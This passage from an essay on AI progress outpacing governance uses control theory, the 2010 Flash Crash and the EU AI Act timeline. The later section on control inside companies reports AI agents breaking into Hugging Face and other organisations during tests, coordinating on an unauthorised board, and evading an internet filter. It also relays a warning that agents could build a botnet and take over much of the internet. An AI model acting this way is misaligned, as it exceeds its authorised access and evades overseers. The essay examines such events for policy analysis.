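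Correction in proportion to the error can therefore stabilise the reactor only if aτ < 1. The error's doubling time is ln 2/a, so the delay must be shorter than 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, doubling times.

| Delay, in doubling times | aτ | Values of k that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.25 | between 1 and 5.7 times a |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | between 1 and 2.5 times a |
| 1.30 | 0.9 | between 1 and 1.17 times a |
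| 1.44 or more | 1 or more | none |

Control becomes fragile well before the delay reaches the limit. At a delay of 1.3 doubling times, a correction that is 20% too strong or slightly too weak makes the system unstable. If the error doubled every four months, as AI task horizons have recently done, the delay would have to stay below about 5.8 months.

Control textbooks treat the same conflict as a basic limit on design. Lecture slides from Aalto University (2023) describe it in terms of frequency. An unstable process sets a minimum speed at which the controller must react, and a delay sets a maximum. If a process is both unstable and slow to respond, there may be no speed that satisfies both limits.

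### How a model makes up for delay

The limit of 1.44 doubling times applies to a controller that responds only to the size of the error. A controller that also responds to how fast the error is changing can tolerate almost twice the delay, up to about 2.9 doubling times, because the rate of change gives some indication of where the error is heading.

A full predictive model can do better still. The controller measures the present temperature and uses it, along with the commands already sent, to predict the temperature when a new command will take effect. It then corrects the predicted error instead of the present one. If the model is exact, the delay drops out of the equation, which becomes dx/dt = (a − k) × x. The error shrinks for any k greater than a, however long the delay.

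Conant and Ashby illustrate this with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes her muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after her blood has cooled. When experimenters blew ice-cold air past a cow, her brain temperature rose without falling first, because nerves in her skin had detected the cold and she had begun to produce heat early. The slower response to cooled blood acts mainly as a reserve. Conant and Ashby showed that correcting errors after they appear always leaves some variation, while acting on their causes can in principle remove it all.

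Prediction has two limits: it cannot undo what happens before the first correction takes effect, and it relies on an accurate estimate of the growth rate. With a doubling time of four minutes and a delay of twelve, an error of 2 degrees grows to 16 degrees before any cooling takes effect, which may destroy the reactor. If the error doubles every three minutes instead, it reaches 32 degrees, twice what the controller prepared for. A regulator can therefore use prediction to compensate for slowness, but only within its prediction horizon. This is the strongest reason to include both modelling and governing in one definition, since a slow institution that loses its ability to forecast also loses its only way to compensate.

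### Where the analogy to societies fails

In the equation, x is a harmful departure from a target, and the correction is meant to bring it to zero. A task horizon is a capability, which few people want to eliminate. The harm that regulators want to limit may grow faster or more slowly than the capability, and nobody has measured the harm's doubling time, so the 5.8-month figure should not be read as the time legislators have to regulate AI.

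Much law also applies before anything goes wrong, whereas the reactor's controller waits for an error and then responds in proportion. A rule that makes a company liable for damage affects its decisions while it is still designing a product. Societies also have many regulators with different delays. An engineer can switch off a faulty service within minutes, an insurer can raise a premium within weeks, and a court may take years.

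The equation also keeps a, k and τ constant, but people respond to the rules that govern them. They may find a way around a rule, which weakens the correction, or lobby against it, which lengthens the delay. Growth in the equation has no ceiling, unlike most growth in the world. Even with these differences, when problems feed on themselves, a response based on old information can be useless or make things worse, and strengthening it does not make up for the delay.

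### The Flash Crash

Financial markets fit the theory better, because prices are numbers, traders react to them within fractions of a second, and exchanges record every trade. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds an analysis of the trading records.

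The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The group had set a computer program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

That instruction created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. In the fourteen seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The resales raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program's sales would rise from 1,800 to 9,000, even if no new buyer had appeared.

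Few traders could absorb the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of the firms that buy and resell within the day never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund group meant to sell. By 2:45:28, the waiting orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

The E-mini fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes, including 1.7% in the last fifteen seconds. At that final pace, its price would have halved in ten minutes. A risk manager who needed five minutes to find out what was happening would have finished after the price hit bottom.

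Market data was also late. According to ForexLive (2010), quotes from the New York Stock Exchange in 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late, or more, for over five minutes starting at 2:44 p.m. The official investigators did not consider this the main cause, but the delay made the situation harder to understand. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the market. Each firm's pause was sensible on its own, but together the pauses removed buyers while the selling continued.

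### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had built this function, called Stop Logic, to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic pauses trading if a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6% at that day's low.

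During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. The price therefore could not fall and set off more selling, and buyers had time to place orders. The exchange then set a starting price by auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. According to CME Group, the exchange's owner, the E-mini reopened at about 1,056.5 and reached 1,097 within three minutes, a rise of almost 4%. By 3:08 p.m. it was close to its level before the fall.

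CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, and we cannot tell from a single case what would have happened without the pause. But the price stopped falling exactly when trading stopped, and the mechanism is plausible. In terms of the delay condition, the pause cut the growth rate, a, to zero for five seconds without making people react any faster.

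The pause also worked without a diagnosis. Stop Logic has no information about why a price is falling, so it responds in the same way to a mistaken order, a panic or a badly designed program. It is close to the trivial model that Virgo and colleagues allow and, like a fire door, it gets round requisite variety because it doesn't need a different response for each cause. Diagnosing the crash took much longer. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Researchers later disputed details, including whether the fund group's program had sold aggressively or had mostly waited for buyers.

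The pause also covered only the E-mini, and some individual shares kept falling as the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some shares traded for a penny because dealers who had to quote a price had entered ones they never expected anyone to accept. The E-mini traded on a single exchange, so one company could pause all trading in it, whereas US shares traded on many exchanges with different rules.

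### Circuit breakers

Exchanges already had a rule, called a circuit breaker, for halting the whole market. They adopted it after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell by 22.6% in a day. According to IEX, a US stock exchange, the circuit breaker was triggered only once before 2020, in October 1997. The Flash Crash did not trigger it because the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, and the threshold was then 10%.

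In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). The uniform halt closed the gap that had opened between markets on 6 May. Regulators took about a month to approve the rule after a crash that had lasted minutes, but once it was in force, trading could be halted without their intervention.

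The market-wide breaker was seriously tested during the Covid-19 pandemic. By 23 March 2020, the S&P 500 had fallen by 7% in a day four times, and each fall halted trading on all exchanges, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020). Share prices still kept falling until that date. The 2010 fall came largely from how people and computers traded, so interrupting trading helped to reverse it. In 2020 investors were reacting to the disease and the loss of business, which a halt could not change, although it could give them time to think.

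### Crashes faster than people

Some crashes end before anyone could notice them, let alone halt trading. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched millisecond price records of many US shares between 2006 and 2011 for cases in which a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about fourteen per trading day.

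Crashes changed character when they lasted less than about 650 milliseconds, and upward spikes when they lasted less than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is under threat. Johnson and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. They conclude that people cannot correct such events as they happen, so regulators have to rely on rules chosen in advance.

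Price records do not show who was trading or why, so the sharp boundary is only suggestive. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared similar events in the US market across several years and found that liquidity plays the dominant role. Liquidity is the supply of waiting orders that lets people trade without moving the price much. When it is low, an ordinary large order might cause a crash without any complicated interaction between algorithms. Henrichs and colleagues agree, though, that fast automated trading makes it extremely difficult to intervene.

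Computers also have delays. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) examines half a second of trading on an otherwise typical day and shows that trades on different exchanges reached the rest of the market after different delays, with several often arriving at once. A program that reacts in a microsecond may therefore be reacting to an outdated price.

The June 2010 rule was too coarse to catch most of these events, because it required a move of 10% and Johnson and colleagues counted anything over 0.8%. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have halted trading in some share many times a day, often after the price had already recovered. To keep trading open, an exchange has to accept that some losses of control will end before it can respond.

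## How far law and institutions lag behind AI

Lawmakers regulating a new technology often don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they find out, the technology may be hard to change. A stock exchange, by contrast, can halt trading automatically because its staff know in advance what kind of event to watch for. AI is even harder to regulate than most new technologies because new models arrive every few months. The EU took more than five years to go from proposing an AI law to enforcing it against the makers of general-purpose models. US governments have acted faster with narrower or voluntary rules, and developers have sometimes stopped their own systems within days of noticing a problem.

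### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to decide what to change. Once they know, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist controls. For example, a city government in 1905 could easily have restricted cars but had no reason to expect smog. By the time chemists explained the smog, in the 1950s, millions of people drove to work.

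*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, argues that experience refutes the extreme form of the dilemma, in which control is impossible. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Even a completely new engine emits gases that chemists understand, so a regulator can limit them without understanding the engine. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse, but competent organisations run them, with several layers of backup. Pollution rules usually arrived late and then caught up. The article counts this as success only where the environment could recover, since a late rule cannot undo a sudden or irreversible collapse.

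Regulators have done worse with harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI has both features. The same model can write a school essay or break into a company's network, depending on who uses it and how. As with nuclear power, though, a regulator has few places to inspect, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models.

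Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to control once it is entrenched. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and notes that Collingridge criticised it and suggested ways to keep technology controllable. The assumption about time fits AI badly, because regulators face both problems at once. Chatbots are already entrenched in offices and schools, while nobody knows what next year's models will be able to do.

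### The pacing problem

Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, which would exist even if technology changed slowly, the pacing problem is about speed. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In an earlier book chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, he argued that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. If he is right, the shelf life of rules (S) is shrinking while the time needed to revise them (R) grows.

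The Delaney Clause, a US law of 1958, shows how long an obsolete rule can survive. It banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. They later found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts blocked them, and Congress did not change the law until 1996. Courts can also lag behind technology. When a US appeals court ruled on the government's antitrust case against Microsoft in 2001, the conduct at issue was six years old and much of the software involved was already obsolete.

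In 2009, the writer Larry Downes stated the pacing problem as a general rule, writing that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018)). The claim is too sweeping, because steady exponential growth alone does not make the law fall further behind.

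### Reasons to legislate late or not at all

Some lawyers doubt that new technology needs much new law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the most useful rules are existing ones, because they do not mention any particular technology. Fraud is illegal whether the swindler uses a forged letter or a deepfake. Judges can extend old principles case by case, whereas legislators have to guess how a technology will develop. Large companies influence new rules, which may lock in early designs and are hard to update because the procedures are cumbersome. Dickinson's example is a Mississippi law that requires social-media platforms to verify users' ages. Small platforms found compliance impossible or too expensive, and one, Bluesky, withdrew from the state.

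General law remains applicable for a long time, which is an advantage when technology changes quickly. But much of it applies only after someone has suffered harm, and the victim has to identify who caused it and prove it in court. A defrauded customer can often do this. It is harder for a company whose servers were attacked by AI agents if even the agents' owner doesn't know that the agents did it. Compensation also fails if the damage is larger than any company could pay.

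Waiting to regulate can have value in itself. Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) compares regulation to an investment that a company can make now or postpone until it knows more. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being harmful, and waiting a year would show whether it is. A permanent rule would prevent all further harm but cost society 30 units, even if the rule proved unnecessary.

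- If the government regulates now, the cost is 30.
- If it waits and the technology is harmless, the cost is 0.
- If it waits and the technology is harmful, society suffers a year of harm, say 20, and then pays 30 for the rule, which makes 50.

Waiting leads to an average loss of 25, which is less than the loss from regulating now, so waiting is the better choice. But if a year of harm caused a loss of 40 instead of 20, the average would rise to 35 and the government should regulate now. A lag is therefore useful when little can go wrong in the meantime, and people who disagree about regulating AI often disagree about how much can go wrong.

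### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The European Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment and credit scoring. General-purpose models fitted this scheme poorly because one model can have thousands of uses. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the proposal, and negotiators added separate rules for such models before they agreed on the text.

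| Date | Event | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes general-purpose models | 31 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
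| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 87 |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the first by sixteen months and the second by twelve. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the reasons in the law's preamble: the technical standards for companies were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies.

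The EU's AI Act took about 63 months to get from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models. At METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks AI can complete would double nine times in that period, a 512-fold increase. Nine is probably too low, since METR's measurements imply at least eight doublings in just the three years to March 2026.

The 512-fold figure shows how much AI can change while one law takes shape. A drafter who set a limit on task length in 2021 would have based it on models hundreds of times weaker, by this measure, than those on sale when enforcement began. But the Act did not become less useful in proportion, because a duty to have outside experts test a model makes sense whether the model can work for a minute or a week.

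The 63-month figure also overstates how long the EU took to respond to these models. Duties on the models' makers applied 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and enforcement began after 44 months. Legislators deliberately made two of the five years a transition period to give companies and authorities time to prepare. A single law is also not enough evidence to conclude that the lag is growing.

The EU can also move faster. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force eight months later. Much of it postpones rules, but it also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).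 The Commission's draft guidelines for applying it are open for comment until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect.

### The first months of enforcement

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

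The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Among other things, it asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about their agents' escapes from test environments.

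In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had reported incidents, as the EU's AI Act requires. But she said the European Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their AI agents are doing.

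By then the Commission had legal powers, and its main obstacle was a lack of information. It could not tell how many incidents had occurred, or how many had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company uses. The Commission has also asked about reports that newer models are technically harder to monitor.

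### Faster and weaker instruments

US states have passed narrower laws in less time. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026, a year after its introduction, though legislators had already spent most of 2024 on a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, takes effect 22 months after its introduction. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. State laws can also be delayed, as in August 2025, when Colorado's legislators postponed their 2024 AI law by five months.

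The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments, and the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises. Each company promised to:

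- monitor its models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- hire an external auditor;
- have an independent committee of its board review the audits and make sure managers fix any problems.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the president called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It does not appear to cover the rest of the industry.

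The deadlines came later, on 3 December, when the companies met officials and agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and that the board committees should have met by then. If the companies keep to this timetable, the basic controls will exist four months after the signing, but as of early December most of what had followed the accord was deadlines.

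| Instrument | Starting point | In effect | Months | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement over general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | Yes |
| EU Digital Omnibus | Proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 | Yes |
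| White House accord | Signing, September 2026 | January 2027 (planned) | 4 | No |

The table makes the accord look faster than it was, because it counts from the date the companies signed and leaves out the negotiations. Even so, it illustrates the case for "soft law", meaning standards and agreements that no court enforces. In *Governing Emerging Technology*, Thierer (2022) calls soft law the second-best option. He recommends it because innovation is so fast and regulation so nearly permanent that traditional governance is unlikely to work. In terms of the delay condition from control theory, soft law shortens the delay but usually makes the correction weaker.

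Existing law has provided some of the missing legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies and can compel them to testify and hand over documents. A new federal task force is studying how to apply existing liability law to AI. Authorities can thus begin applying Dickinson's general-purpose law within months, although an investigation may take years to produce a judgment.

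According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, new federal legislation has become more likely since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, sees an opportunity to discuss global rules with Congress but expects it to take time.

### Control inside the companies

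Developers can respond to problems with their own systems much sooner than any legislature can, but only once they notice them. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

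METR's investigation that month found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had been training models with access to a shared message board for months and detected this only after the breach.

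Anthropic also missed incidents involving its own models. In July it disclosed that they had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

Anthropic then halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI also suspended part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

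On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in training and testing its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

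These events are evidence that developers both lost control and regained it. In July the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Once OpenAI knew, it could act within days. A training pause, like the five-second halt in the E-mini, doesn't require a full diagnosis. The shelved release is stronger evidence of control than the pauses, because OpenAI found the fault before the public had the model. But the September escape came after the August pause, so the earlier safeguards had not been enough.

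A developer can also pause only the systems it runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could build a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and take over much of the internet. If agents were running on other people's machines, stopping the developer's own training would no longer stop them. The remedies of 2026 would then no longer work, though Amodei did not offer his estimate as a measurement.

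### The case for slowing AI down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind, the recent acceleration of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He had compared political institutions in another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Since passing laws takes time, he wants companies to act in parallel with legislators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

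1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down. A slowdown would depend on rivals, on an exemption from US competition law that would let them negotiate, and eventually on a "speed limit" for self-improving AI. Amodei compares that limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and considers it barely possible.

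AI companies have a practical reason not to slow down alone. If the leading company pauses for a year when its closest rival is four months behind, it delays the most capable models by only about four months. It would also lose its influence over how the industry behaves. But the same reasoning applies to every company, so each can favour a slowdown while none begins one. "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter discussed in Mowshowitz's post, calls only for preparations to slow AI if that becomes necessary, which companies could support without agreeing on when to start.

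*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, makes a more general argument about institutions. It argues that if AI that speeds up research drove a century of technological progress in a decade or less, people would have to make a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship and the rights of digital minds, among other things.

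The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. If change had come ten times as fast, diplomats would have had little more than two years. At that pace, a law that took 63 months, like the AI Act, would span 52 years' worth of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think people can always leave such problems to future AI systems, and they want governments and others to prepare now. This is less drastic than slowing AI down and would be useful even if progress continued at full speed.

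### The case against a slowdown

Opponents of a slowdown point to what people would lose, and Amodei acknowledges this loss. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, as Amodei expects, some people will die because of a delay. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he wants to restrict exports of advanced chips. Critics who doubt that such restrictions would work can agree with him about the danger and still reject his remedy.

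Another worry is that large companies would benefit. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting them use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. An agreement among the leading developers to limit progress would resemble a cartel, so it needs a legal exemption. Embedded evaluators would reduce the risk that companies use safety as a false excuse, but they would not tell smaller companies whether the agreed limits were fair.

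Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing his company's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Case-by-case delays let each company use its detailed knowledge of its own model, but they work only if the company finds the fault in time and is willing to lose sales. Outsiders cannot easily check either condition.

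Supporters of a slowdown also have to show that people would use the extra time well. Amodei, quoted in the Financial Express article *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. A year or two would be enough time to pass a law like California's, but not to repeat the EU's five-year process.

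The simple model of shelf life gives a similar result. At the recent pace, a rule that stays usable until AI can handle tasks four times as long lasts about eight months. If progress slowed to half that pace, the rule would last sixteen months, still far less than 63. For a law that takes 63 months to stay usable for equally long, the length of tasks AI can handle would have to take more than 31 months to double. A moderate slowdown would therefore help only governments that also learned to act faster.

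### Speeding up government

Legislators can shorten revision time by deciding in advance how to revise a rule. They can make a law expire unless they renew it, require regular reviews, or let a regulator change specific parts. Every two years, California officials reviewed the state's 1990 requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles. The reviews let officials adjust to what carmakers could build, but also led to repeated delays and left companies unsure what to expect. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and it lets the Commission change that number without a new Act.

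AI could also shorten some of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could greatly improve coordination and make government more competent. Officials could use it to compare drafts, find contradictions between laws or search thousands of incident reports for a common cause. The Commission is planning a modest step of this kind, an automated form for organisations that must assess how a high-risk AI system affects people's rights.

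The steps that AI doesn't speed up would limit how much faster it could make lawmaking. Suppose analysis and drafting took a third of the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force. If AI had done that work instantly, the process would still have taken 26 months, because governments and members of parliament would have needed just as long to consult the public and reach a compromise. They could shorten those stages too, but citizens and smaller companies would then have less chance to object to a bad rule.

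Regulated companies can use the same tools to produce longer filings and more legal challenges, which would take up some of the time officials saved. Software could also help the AI Office's evaluation unit assemble the overall picture that Virkkunen said was missing, but only from incidents that companies had noticed and reported.

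## The dispute over whether it has already begun

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity had begun, and some scientists, analysts and other executives disagreed. The two sides often meant different things by the term, such as the speed of science, or machines that improve themselves or outdo people at everything. Few asked whether people can still model and govern the systems they depend on.

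### Claims from 2021 to 2026

Allenby did ask that question in September 2021, and wanted to know how people would recognise the first stages of a singularity. He listed six signs and wrote "Check" after each:

- technology changes faster and faster, and increasingly drives its own change;
- institutions that have worked since the Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution break down;
- people under stress retreat into simple stories and look for whatever confirms them;
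- even the most capable organisations, such as the US military and the Chinese Communist Party, cannot fully cope with the world's complexity;
- governments adopt policies based on fantasy;
- governing institutions become obsolete as the assumptions behind them stop holding.

ChatGPT appeared almost fifteen months later and made the word popular again. Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) reported that Silicon Valley was obsessed with the idea and that debate about it comes in waves. Axios rated the threat as minimal, partly because experts who could not predict where AI would be in a month could hardly predict when a singularity would arrive. But if the word refers to a limit on foresight, the experts' inability to predict AI's progress a month ahead is evidence for a singularity.

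On 10 June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He did not define the singularity. By "event horizon" he seems to have meant a point of no return rather than a limit on foresight, because he went on to predict that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. His evidence was that scientists were already using AI to do AI research faster, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". This is a low standard for recursive self-improvement, the loop Good described in which AI systems build better AI systems. By that standard, the takeoff would have started decades ago, when engineers began using computers to design better computers.

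Altman also predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI systems capable of novel insights, and the autumn's mathematical results support this. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine and people able to adapt to almost anything. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Mowshowitz objected to the assumption that people would keep up with the change, but did not dispute its speed.

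Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and an AI company, has said since January 2026 that the singularity is here, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a company conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". He was claiming only that it is close, and he didn't say how close, so his remark could remain true for years.

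On 25 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a podcast released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He again gave no definition. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including the attack.

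Musk repeated the claim on 22 November, two days after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, this time saying that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not name the model he meant or offer specific evidence. The same day, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang was warning about a loss of control that he thought people could still prevent, though probably only if the whole industry left its "default path".

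### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case that the singularity has begun. On 17 October 2026 he addressed economists, bankers and policymakers at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. In the lecture, printed in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he described the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He believed that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

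His argument has four steps:

1. For half a century, most countries have needed more and more researchers while each researcher has achieved less, because new ideas have become harder to find.
2. AI can now do part of this work. It took over much of programming first, and Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.
3. In 2026 the same began to happen in science. Clark cited mathematical results, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, drugs in trials that AI largely designed, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment by themselves.
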